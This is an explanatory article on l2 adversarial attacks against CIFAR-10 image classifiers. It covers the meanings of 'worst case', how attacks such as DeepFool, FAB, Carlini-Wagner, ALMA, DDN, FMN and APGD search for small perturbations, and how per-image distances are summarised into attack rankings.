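# Average-case and worst-case rankings of l2 adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers

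## Adversarial examples and the meanings of "worst case"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is a change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, and the error is a wrong label. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change. Researchers have published many attacks and rank them by how small a change each one finds on the same images and models.

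In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) trace research on adversaries who try to fool learned classifiers back to 2004. They credit adversarial examples in the present sense to two 2013 papers, one by Szegedy and colleagues and one by Biggio and colleagues.

### Images, logits and the decision boundary

CIFAR-10, a common test bed, is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers hold back 10,000 of the images for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image is therefore a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

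A classifier takes those numbers and returns ten scores, called logits, one for each class. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two largest logits are equal, so a point that crosses it changes its label. An attack adds a perturbation δ to an image x. It succeeds if every colour value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1 and the classifier assigns x + δ any label other than the true one.

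Most of the attacks in these rankings are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which measure how each logit responds to a tiny change in each colour value. Real attackers often know less, but Carlini and colleagues defend assuming full knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers with less knowledge, but the reverse does not hold.

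### How large is a perturbation of 0.5?

The l2 norm measures the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The budget, ε, is the largest size an attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard of defences, sets the l2 budget on CIFAR-10 at 0.5.

A perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each one by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is a little over two steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale. A perturbation of the same size could instead move one colour value of one pixel by half its full range and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A uniform mid-grey image has an l2 norm of about 27.7, so the perturbation is less than 2% of that norm.

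The effect of such a budget depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images that two networks of the same design both classified correctly, and searched for the nearest boundary point around each. The undefended network was trained only on ordinary images, while the other was also trained on images perturbed by an attack with a budget of 0.5. The figures below give robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget, scaled to each network's accuracy on unaltered test images.

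| Budget (l2) | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% |

A budget of 0.1 changes each colour value by less than half a step when spread evenly, yet it reduces the undefended network's accuracy by almost half. At 0.5, that network's accuracy falls to zero, while the other network keeps about two thirds of its accuracy.

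The second network was trained with adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulated as a min-max problem. The inner step is an attack that looks for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the model's loss (its numerical measure of error). The outer step adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the images the attack produced. The table also shows that the adversarially trained network does worse on unaltered images.

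### Why researchers use the l2 norm

A real attacker doesn't have to keep the l2 norm of a perturbation below 0.5. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter can crop it, rotate it or paste text over it. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) acknowledge that the l2 setting may not be particularly realistic for images, but defend it as a basic case that both theory and experiment can handle. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, so the length of the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, and the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. Researchers can therefore use it to study what classifiers have learned as well as to attack them.

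Carlini and colleagues also argue, on security grounds, that although robustness to small l2 changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, a model that fails this easy, well-defined test will almost certainly fail the harder ones too. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and they list uses for it outside security, including transfer learning and interpretability.

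The argument holds only if the perturbation doesn't change the true label. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) includes hand-picked CIFAR-10 examples in which the attack, to fool an adversarially trained model, had to change the image so much that it resembled another class. A classifier that changes its answer on such an image has arguably made no mistake. Small budgets such as 0.5 are meant to rule out changes this large.

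### The two problems that attacks solve

Attacks fall into two families, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, describe as two ways of settling one trade-off between a confident error and a small perturbation. A fixed-budget attack takes the size as given and makes the error as bad as possible:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

where y is the true label. A minimum-norm attack takes the error as given and makes the size as small as possible:

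minimise ‖δ‖₂ over all δ for which the classifier gets x + δ wrong.

In both, x + δ must remain a valid image.

The second problem yields more information. Once an attack has found a distance d(x) for every test image, the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images with d(x) greater than ε, where d(x) is zero for images the model already misclassifies. One run therefore gives the whole robustness curve, the plot of robust accuracy against budget, while one run of a fixed-budget attack gives a single point on it. To compare the two families, Cinà and colleagues ran fixed-budget attacks at different budgets and kept, for each image, the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded.

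### Every result is an upper bound

Neither problem has a closed-form solution when the classifier is a deep network. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers rely on attacks that search for a solution but may not find it.

The misses all push the result in the same direction. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.4 that fools the model, the true minimum for that image is at most 0.4, and no later experiment can raise it. If the attack finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, states the asymmetry in these terms: success proves that the model can be fooled on that image, and failure leaves the matter open. A measured distance is thus an upper bound on the true distance, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust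 accuracy. (Certification methods prove lower bounds instead, but Croce and colleagues found these often far too pessimistic, especially for models whose training did not include certification.)

A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) gives an example. DEEPSEC, a benchmark of attacks and defences, reported that a simple one-step attack fooled its handwritten-digit classifier 30.4% of the time. Carlini's version of the attack, run on the same model with the same budget, succeeded 66% of the time. The first result makes the model look about twice as robust as the second does.

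The one-sided error makes attacks easier to rank. When two attacks find valid perturbations of different sizes for the same image and model, the smaller one is closer to the true minimum, even if that minimum is unknown. The comparison does not show how far the smaller perturbation is above the minimum.

### Four worst cases and their averages

Carlini and colleagues give two formal definitions of robustness. One is the expected value, over images, of the largest loss within a budget, and the other is the expected value of the smallest distance to an error. Both take the worst case for each image and then average across images, so a result called "worst-case" is usually already partly an average. The phrase has at least four uses in this literature.

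| Worst case over | Meaning | Average it contrasts with |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | The smallest change that causes an error on one image | Changes in random directions |
| Images | The test images on which an attack needs its largest perturbations | Mean or median over the test set |
| Attacks | For each image, the smallest perturbation that any of several attacks finds | Mean over the attacks, or the best single attack |
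| Models | The model on which an attack falls furthest short of the best known result | Mean over the models |

**Perturbations.** Random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary is nearly flat around an image, random noise must be about √d times larger than the worst perturbation to cross it, where d is the number of dimensions. This is because a random direction in high dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary, so only about 1/√d of the noise's length points towards it. For CIFAR-10 the factor is about 55. An image at distance 0.1 from the boundary would need random noise of size 5.5, or about 25 steps per colour value, compared with half a step for the worst perturbation.

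The bounds are loose for a single random direction but tighter when the attacker can search within a random subspace. For a subspace of m dimensions, the predicted factor is √(d/m). Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on a small CIFAR-10 network. With one hundredth of the dimensions available, the predicted factor is 10, and they measured an average of 11. Random testing is also likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

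Distances to the boundary vary widely between images in the same test set. On Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network, attacks succeeded on 5 of the 100 images with perturbations of size 0.1 or less, but still failed on 3 at size 2. Some of this variation is related to what the image shows. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) estimated how often a prediction survives random changes to an image and found frogs significantly more robust than airplanes. Images far from the boundary tended to be brighter, with more contrast between object and background.

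"Hardest" is ambiguous here because the images nearest the decision boundary are the worst for the defender but the easiest for the attacker. In a comparison of attacks, the hard images are those farthest from the boundary, which require the largest perturbations. The median distance is the perturbation budget at which an attack succeeds on half the images, so it does not measure how the attack performs on the hard ones. Two attacks with equal medians may differ widely on the other half.

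Averaging a defence's results over several attacks gives it credit for resisting weak ones. Goodfellow's hypothetical example is a model with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The mean is about 38%, but the model is broken because an attacker will choose the third attack. DEEPSEC made this mistake when it marked one CIFAR-10 defence as best because it had the highest average security over all attacks. Carlini points out that earlier work had already found this defence less accurate under attack than adversarial training.

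Taking the best single attack is better, but it can still overestimate the model's robustness. Suppose one attack fools a model on only the first of two images, and another on only the second. Each has an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on each image gets 100%. With n attacks that each succeed on a different one of n images, each attack alone has an error rate of 1/n, and the combination still reaches 100%. The same logic applies to distances. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the smallest distance that any attack in a pool has found for each image, and uses the resulting curve as the standard for judging single attacks. This curve is the worst case over that pool only, so a new attack can lower it.

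**Models.** Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on every model, because each makes assumptions about the model, and the best attack on one may do much worse on another. Cinà and colleagues respond by scoring each attack on several models and ranking by the mean, so that an attack tailored to one model gains little. But an attack can have a high mean and still do badly on one model. For example, an attack that scores 99 out of 100 on four models and 50 on a fifth averages 89.2, and ranks above an attack that scores 88 on all five. Someone testing a new defence, without knowing which of the five models it resembles, might well prefer the second attack.

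The usual ranking of l2 attacks thus averages over images and then over models. The top-ranked attack may not find the smallest perturbation on a given image, keep its lead on the images that are hardest to attack, supply the best results when several attacks are pooled, or perform well on the model where it is weakest. Each possibility needs separate evidence.

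## How l2 attacks search for a small perturbation

A gradient-based l2 attack starts at a correctly classified image and moves it step by step until the label changes. For a linear classifier, one step is enough, because the decision boundary is flat and a formula gives its nearest point. Deep networks have curved boundaries, and the algorithms below handle the curvature in different ways.

The margin f(x) is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. The classifier is correct when f(x) is positive and wrong when it is negative. The measure of an attack's compute is its query count, the total number of forward and backward passes it makes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes the gradient of one number derived from them.

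### DeepFool and the flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two inputs and two classes, whose margin is f(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, 4). Suppose the margin at the image is 1. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

Here ‖w‖ is 5, so δ = −(1/25)(3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16). It changes the margin by 3 × (−0.12) + 4 × (−0.16) = −1, which brings it to zero. The length of δ is |f(x)|/‖w‖ = 1/5 = 0.2. No shorter perturbation brings the margin to zero, because moving x by one unit changes the margin by at most 5.

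*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula to deep networks. At each step, DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, using the gradient as w, and moves to the boundary of that approximation. It computes new gradients and repeats until the label changes. Because the procedure tends to end on the boundary itself, DeepFool finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

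With ten classes, there are nine boundaries to consider. For each wrong class, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the correct class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the image toward the nearest boundary, which may not belong to the class with the second-largest logit. For example, a class that trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 2 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 10 is 0.2 away.

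DeepFool usually needs few steps. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the older method they compared it with took more than 50 seconds. But they describe DeepFool as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation.

A curved example shows why. Let the image have two colour values, (0.5, 0), and let the margin be f(a, b) = 1 − b − a². At the image the margin is 0.75 and its gradient is (−1, −1), so DeepFool adds (0.375, 0.375). That point is already on the wrong side, and the attack stops with a perturbation of length 0.530, before the 2% extension. The nearest boundary point is only 0.442 away, in a slightly different direction. DeepFool stops at the first error it meets, and nothing in its update rule pulls the result back towards the original image. (SuperDeepFool, a later variant, adds a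 correction for this.)

### FAB: staying close to the original image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack adds the pull toward the original image that DeepFool lacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linear approximation and its choice of the nearest class but use them differently. One iteration runs as follows.

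1. Project the current point onto the flat approximate boundary, and project the original image onto the same boundary. Both projections respect the limits of 0 and 1 on colour values.
2. Take a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original image's projection is α = d₁/(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the current point's distance to the flat boundary and d₂ is the original image's. A fixed maximum caps α.
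3. Step slightly past the boundary.
4. If the classifier now errs, record the point and move 10% of the way back towards the original image.

The weighting accounts for the linear approximation being accurate only near the current point. When that point is already close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays near the current point. The backward step then moves the starting point for the next iteration closer to the original.

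On the curved example, without step 3, the first four perturbations that FAB records have lengths 0.530, 0.457, 0.453 and 0.451. The first is the same one DeepFool finds. After that, the perturbations move along the boundary towards the true minimum of 0.442, quickly at first and then slowly. At the end of a run, FAB uses three more forward passes to search for the exact point where the line between the original image and the best result crosses the boundary.

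FAB has no step size to tune, and Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change its result. Its drawback is that each iteration takes a lot of computation. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, but finding the nearest class takes a gradient for every class. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) measured 2,001 forward and 10,000 backward passes for 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, or ten backward passes per iteration.

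### Three losses

The other attacks combine the logits into one number, a loss, whose gradient takes only one backward pass to compute. The table defines three common losses so that a larger value is better for the attacker. It also lists their values for a three-class classifier, first with logits 5, 3 and 1 and then with the same logits multiplied by 100. The first logit belongs to the true class y, p_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to y, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

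| Loss | Formula | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.14 | 0 |
| Logit difference | largest wrong logit − z_y, which equals −f(x) | −2 | −200 |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | −f(x) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both sets of logits give the same label, and the scaling does not move the decision boundary, but it makes the cross-entropy loss unusable for the attack. The gradient of that loss weights each wrong logit by the probability of its class, and in the last column the second class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰. This rounds to zero in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the gradient vanishes and the attack has no direction to follow.

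The logit difference keeps a usable gradient but grows with the logits. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces the DLR loss, which is designed to remove that dependence as well. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong.

Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made only a marginal difference to l2 attacks on models trained for l2 robustness. On models trained for robustness to a different norm, which limits the largest change to any colour value, the logit difference was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single model. For l2 attacks, DLR therefore seems more useful as a safeguard against an unusual model than as a general improvement.

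### Carlini-Wagner: putting a price on the error

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine the two goals of a minimum-norm attack, a small perturbation and a wrong label, in one sum and minimise

‖δ‖² + c · max(f(x + δ), 0).

The second term is zero once the classifier errs, and the weight c sets how heavily the objective weighs causing an error against keeping the perturbation small. This version looks for any wrong label, though another aims at a chosen one. An earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues had the same structure with cross-entropy as the loss.

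Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidate losses. Four always succeeded, and of those, cross-entropy gave the largest perturbations. On handwritten digits with random target classes, its perturbations averaged 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit difference. The order was the same on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that a fixed c can balance the two terms only if the terms stay in proportion throughout the search, and cross-entropy changes too unevenly for that.

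The attack must also keep colour values between 0 and 1. Clipping values to this range after each step can disturb optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. The attack therefore writes each colour value of the perturbed image as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies in the range, and searches over v. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent reached equally good results but took longer.

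The weight c is hard to choose because the right value depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the distance to the boundary. In the linear case with w = (3, 4) and a margin of 1, a step of length t < 0.2 towards the boundary gives an objective of t² + c(1 − 5t), which is smallest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack therefore stops at 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and fails. It reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.08. If all logits were ten times larger, c = 0.008 would be enough.

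In this example, any c above 0.08 still gives exactly 0.2, but in a deep network a large c can lead the search to a poor solution. The first steps then reduce the margin as fast as possible, with almost no penalty for the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest c that succeeds. This choice came within 5% of the result for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

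The attack finds that value by binary search, rerunning the whole optimisation for each c. In their comparison of losses, they tried 20 values with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 in all. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on handwritten digits, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained models often need the higher values. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops searching when c passes an upper bound, so a failed attack may reflect that bound rather than the model's robustness.

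Much of this computation is unnecessary on ordinary models. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with up to nine weights. Increasing the iterations per weight from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the number of passes per image from about 16,000 to about 156,000, but the median perturbation stayed at 0.40.

### PDGD and ALMA: adjusting the weight during the search

Two later attacks keep the sum but change the weight as they go, so that one run is enough.

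PDGD, or primal-dual gradient descent, comes from Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*. They treat the search as a game in which one player chooses the perturbation and the other chooses the weights. The first player minimises

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e^f(x+δ)),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive and add up to 1. After every step, the second player raises λ₂ if the classifier is still right and lowers it if the classifier errs. It multiplies the weight by a factor instead of adding to it, which keeps the weight positive. The attack stores the smallest successful perturbation it has seen.

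The two players use different information. The perturbation needs a gradient, so its update uses the smooth logistic loss in the formula. The weight doesn't, so its update depends only on whether the label is wrong. Because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero, it also keeps pushing a little after the point has crossed the boundary, where the Carlini-Wagner loss would stop. Matyasko and Chau ran 500 iterations from a random starting point near the image, and could repeat this from other starting points. (PDPGD, the variant in their title, replaces the gradient step on the norm with an exact formula, which matters mostly for norms without a usable gradient.)

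ALMA, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks, uses a more elaborate penalty. Rony and colleagues take the DLR fraction without its minus sign, so that y = f(x + δ)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) is positive while the classifier is right. They then minimise the size of the perturbation plus a penalty P(y):

- P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y is zero or more
- P(y) = μy/(1 − ρy) if y is negative

The slope of the penalty at the boundary is μ, which works like the weight c. The second parameter, ρ, controls how fast the penalty steepens on the correct side and flattens on the wrong side.

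At each step, ALMA moves μ part of the way towards the slope of the penalty at the current point. In runs of 1,000 steps, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times that slope. With μ = ρ = 1, a y of 0.5 gives a slope of 2.125 and raises μ to about 1.11, while a y of −0.5 gives a slope of 0.44 and lowers μ to about 0.94. So μ grows while the classifier is right and shrinks while it is wrong. The size of the change depends on how far the point is from the boundary, whereas PDGD's rule uses only which side of the boundary the point is on.

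A standard augmented Lagrangian method solves the inner problem almost completely before it updates μ, which is too slow for an attack with a few hundred steps. Updating μ at every step is faster but makes μ spike, so the averaging is needed. On one handwritten digit, the final perturbation had size 2.13 without the averaging and 1.71 with it.

Every ten steps, ALMA raises ρ by 20% if it has not yet found an error and y has fallen by less than 5%. The step size stays constant until ALMA finds its first error, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. A long search for the first error therefore leaves fewer steps for refining it.

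### DDN and FMN: adjusting the radius

Decoupling Direction and Norm, or DDN, does without a weight. It holds the perturbation at a set length, the radius ε, and uses the gradient only to turn it. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Add a step of fixed length α in the direction of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the classifier was wrong at the current point, or by 1 + γ if it was right.
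3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, and cut off colour values outside the range from 0 to 1.

DDN scales the gradient to a fixed length, so large changes in the size of cross-entropy gradients during a search, even by orders of magnitude, matter little unless the gradients vanish. DDN also never has to balance the loss against the perturbation's size, because the radius depends only on the predicted label.

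The radius starts at 1. Suppose γ is 0.05 and the classifier errs at every radius above 0.92 in the current direction. The radius first increases because the original image is correctly classified.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 1.050 | 0.998 | 0.948 | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.898 | 0.943 |
| Classifier | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |

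From step 3, the radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each decrease and increase together multiply it by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the successful radii decrease slowly, from 0.948 to 0.945 to 0.943. By step 25, the attack has reached 0.922, within about 0.2% of the limit.

The fixed start and the constant factor slow DDN down when the true distance is far from 1. An undefended network may misclassify an image at a distance of 0.1. Getting there from 1.05 takes 46 decreases with γ = 0.05, nearly half of a 100-step run. With γ = 0.01, another value that Matyasko and Chau tried in their tests of DDN, it takes about 230. The direction keeps improving during these steps, but at radii where almost any direction works.

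The Fast Minimum-norm attack, or FMN, estimates the starting radius from the model. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use DeepFool's distance formula for this. Until the attack finds its first error, the radius is

ε = ‖δ‖ + f(x + δ)/‖∇f(x + δ)‖,

the current length plus the estimated distance still to go. In the example with w = (3, 4), FMN sets the radius to 0 + 1/5 = 0.2 straight away, where DDN would begin near 1.

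After the first success, FMN multiplies the radius by 1 − γ or 1 + γ as DDN does, but it decreases γ over the run along a cosine curve. If γ falls from 0.05 to 0, it is 0.025 halfway through and 0.007 after three quarters, so the attack crosses the boundary in smaller steps. The gradient step shrinks in the same way. After a success, FMN also caps the radius at the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far.

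FMN's search path also differs from DDN's in two ways. FMN follows the gradient of the logit difference, which is less likely to vanish than the gradient of cross-entropy. It also shortens the perturbation only when it is longer than ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to exactly ε, so FMN can also search inside the ball. Pintor and colleagues made the second change mainly for other norms, and for l2 they report results comparable to those of the best existing attacks, but not better. FMN can also start from an image of another class, after a ten-step search for a point near the boundary.

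### APGD: the largest loss within a budget

The fixed-budget attacks in these rankings derive from projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a step of fixed length that increases the loss, then shortens the perturbation to the budget ε if it is longer than that. Croce and Hein identify the fixed step size as a weakness because a poor choice can leave the loss on a plateau no matter how many iterations follow. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically.

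Let P(·) stand for shortening the perturbation to the budget and keeping colour values valid, and let η be the step size. From the current point x_k, APGD computes

z = P(x_k + η · gradient),

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1})).

The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous movement to steady the search while the steps are large. The first steps are very large because η starts at 2ε, the diameter of the ball of allowed perturbations (1.0 for a budget of 0.5).

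The step size can change only at checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, so the attack explores for a while before it can narrow the search, and then may narrow it more often. At a checkpoint APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

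Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The user sets only the number of iterations. In tests on models trained for l2 robustness, Croce and Hein found that APGD gave the best results more often than PGD, with or without momentum, for each of the three losses.

An attack that accepts any wrong label tends to chase the class with the second-largest logit, and as the DeepFool example showed, that class may not have the nearest boundary. APGD-t guards against this by running APGD once for each of several target classes and keeping the best result. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so nine targets cover them all. The loss for target t is

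−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator differs from the one in ordinary DLR because that one would equal the numerator if the target had the third-largest logit. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, and its gradient would be zero. With 100 iterations per target, APGD-t takes 900 forward and 900 backward passes for a single budget. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks, includes APGD-t in this form.

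### From a fixed budget to a smallest perturbation

Cinà and colleagues search for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack such as APGD succeeds. For l2 attacks, they start at ε = 1, then halve the budget after each success or double it after each failure until they have one budget that works and one that doesn't. They then run a binary search between those two budgets, for ten runs of the attack in total.

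Suppose an attack works perfectly and the image is 0.3 from the boundary. The attack succeeds at budgets of 1 and 0.5 and fails at 0.25. The seven remaining runs use budgets of 0.375, 0.3125, 0.281, 0.297, 0.305, 0.301 and 0.299. The last run fails, which leaves an upper bound of 0.301 and an interval 0.002 wide.

A real attack can fail by bad luck. If it fails at 0.375, the search continues only between 0.375 and 0.5. The result is still a valid upper bound, but at least 25% too high. Such failures are more likely in short runs, and Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 passes per image for the whole search. With ten runs, each gets 200 passes, or about 100 iterations of APGD. If each run had to split its 200 passes among nine targets, each target would get about 11 iterations.

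Without such a limit, the search requires a lot of computation. Rony and colleagues combined APGD-t with a binary search to a precision of 0.01, which took about 10,700 passes per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,000 for ALMA with 1,000 iterations.

The table below compares the attacks, including the number of passes each needs per iteration on CIFAR-10, based on counts by Matyasko and Chau and by Rony and colleagues. Comparing attacks at equal numbers of iterations is unfair because 2,000 passes are enough for 1,000 iterations of DDN but only about 166 of FAB.

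| Attack | Problem solved | Loss | Control of step or radius | Passes per iteration (forward + backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Minimum norm, stopping at the first error | None; logit gaps and their gradients | Distance to the linearised boundary | 1 + about 10 |
| FAB | Minimum norm | None; logit gaps and their gradients | Projections, with a 10% move back after each error | 2 + 10 |
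| Carlini-Wagner | Minimum norm | Logit difference, zero after an error | Adam; binary search for the weight c | 1 + 1, repeated for each c |
| PDGD | Minimum norm | Logistic loss of the margin | Adam; weight changes at every step | 1 + 1 |
| ALMA | Minimum norm | DLR inside a penalty | Weight changes at every step; step size decays after the first error | 1 + 1 |
| DDN | Minimum norm | Cross-entropy | Radius changes by a constant factor | 1 + 1 |
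| FMN | Minimum norm | Logit difference | Radius from a distance estimate, then by a shrinking factor | 1 + 1 |
| APGD | Fixed budget | Cross-entropy or DLR | Step size halves at checkpoints | 1 + 1, repeated for each budget |
| APGD-t | Fixed budget | Targeted DLR | As APGD | 1 + 1, repeated for each target and budget |

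## How distances on many images become one score

Running an attack on a test set produces one distance for each image, but a ranking needs one number for each attack. For example, on five correctly classified images, attack A might find perturbations of size 0.10 on four images and 2.0 on the fifth, while attack B finds 0.15 on the same four and 0.60 on the fifth. A finds smaller perturbations on most of the images but a much larger one on the hard image, so which attack ranks higher depends on how the distances are summarized.

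### Mean, median and success rate

Let d_i be the distance that an attack finds on image i, with n images in all. It is zero if the model already misclassifies the image, and infinite if the attack finds nothing. Papers on new attacks mostly use three summaries of these numbers:

- The mean distance is (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n)/n.
- The median distance is the middle value of the sorted list.
- The success rate at budget ε is the share of images with d_i ≤ ε. Robust accuracy at ε is one minus this share.

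| Summary | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.48 | 0.24 | B |
| Median distance | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
| Success rate at budget 0.12 | 80% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at budget 0.3 | 80% | 80% | Tie |
| Success rate at budget 1.0 | 80% | 100% | B |

Attack A loses on the mean because its largest distance, 2.0, outweighs the other four, which add up to 0.4. It wins on the median because the median doesn't depend on how large that distance is. The success rate can favour either attack, depending on the budget.

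A failed attack counts as an infinite distance, which makes the mean infinite, so papers usually average over successes only. An attack's score can then improve when it fails on an image. If A had found nothing on the fifth image, its mean over successes would drop from 0.48 to 0.10, and it would beat B. The median can include failures, but it can stay the same even if the attack fails on 49% of the images.

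### What the FAB, DDN and FMN papers reported

Croce and Hein published mean l2 distances in their paper on FAB. They averaged over the images that the network classified correctly at first and on which the attack succeeded. These are their results for three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Adversarially trained for l2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
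| Adversarially trained with a limit on the largest single change | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

DeepFool's perturbations are about 30% larger than FAB's on all three networks, while Carlini-Wagner and FAB never differ by more than 0.01 in distance. Carlini-Wagner was much faster, however, taking about 3,700 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 12,100 seconds for FAB with 100 restarts.

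The table has no column for PGD because PGD uses a fixed budget and so doesn't find a smallest distance for each image that could be averaged. Croce and Hein therefore based their main comparison on robust accuracy at five budgets per network, chosen to cover the range from ordinary accuracy down to zero. The results for the network trained for l2 robustness were as follows. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and PGD and FAB each had 100 restarts.

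| Budget | DeepFool | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 65.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 48.8% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
| 0.75 | 42.2% | 36.4% | 32.6% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 33.0% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| 1.25 | 22.4% | 31.2% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

PGD beats DeepFool at the three smaller budgets and loses to it at the two larger ones. PGD is less than one percentage point behind FAB at a budget of 0.5, but almost 20 points behind at 1.25. The result at 0.5 alone would not show PGD's weakness at larger budgets.

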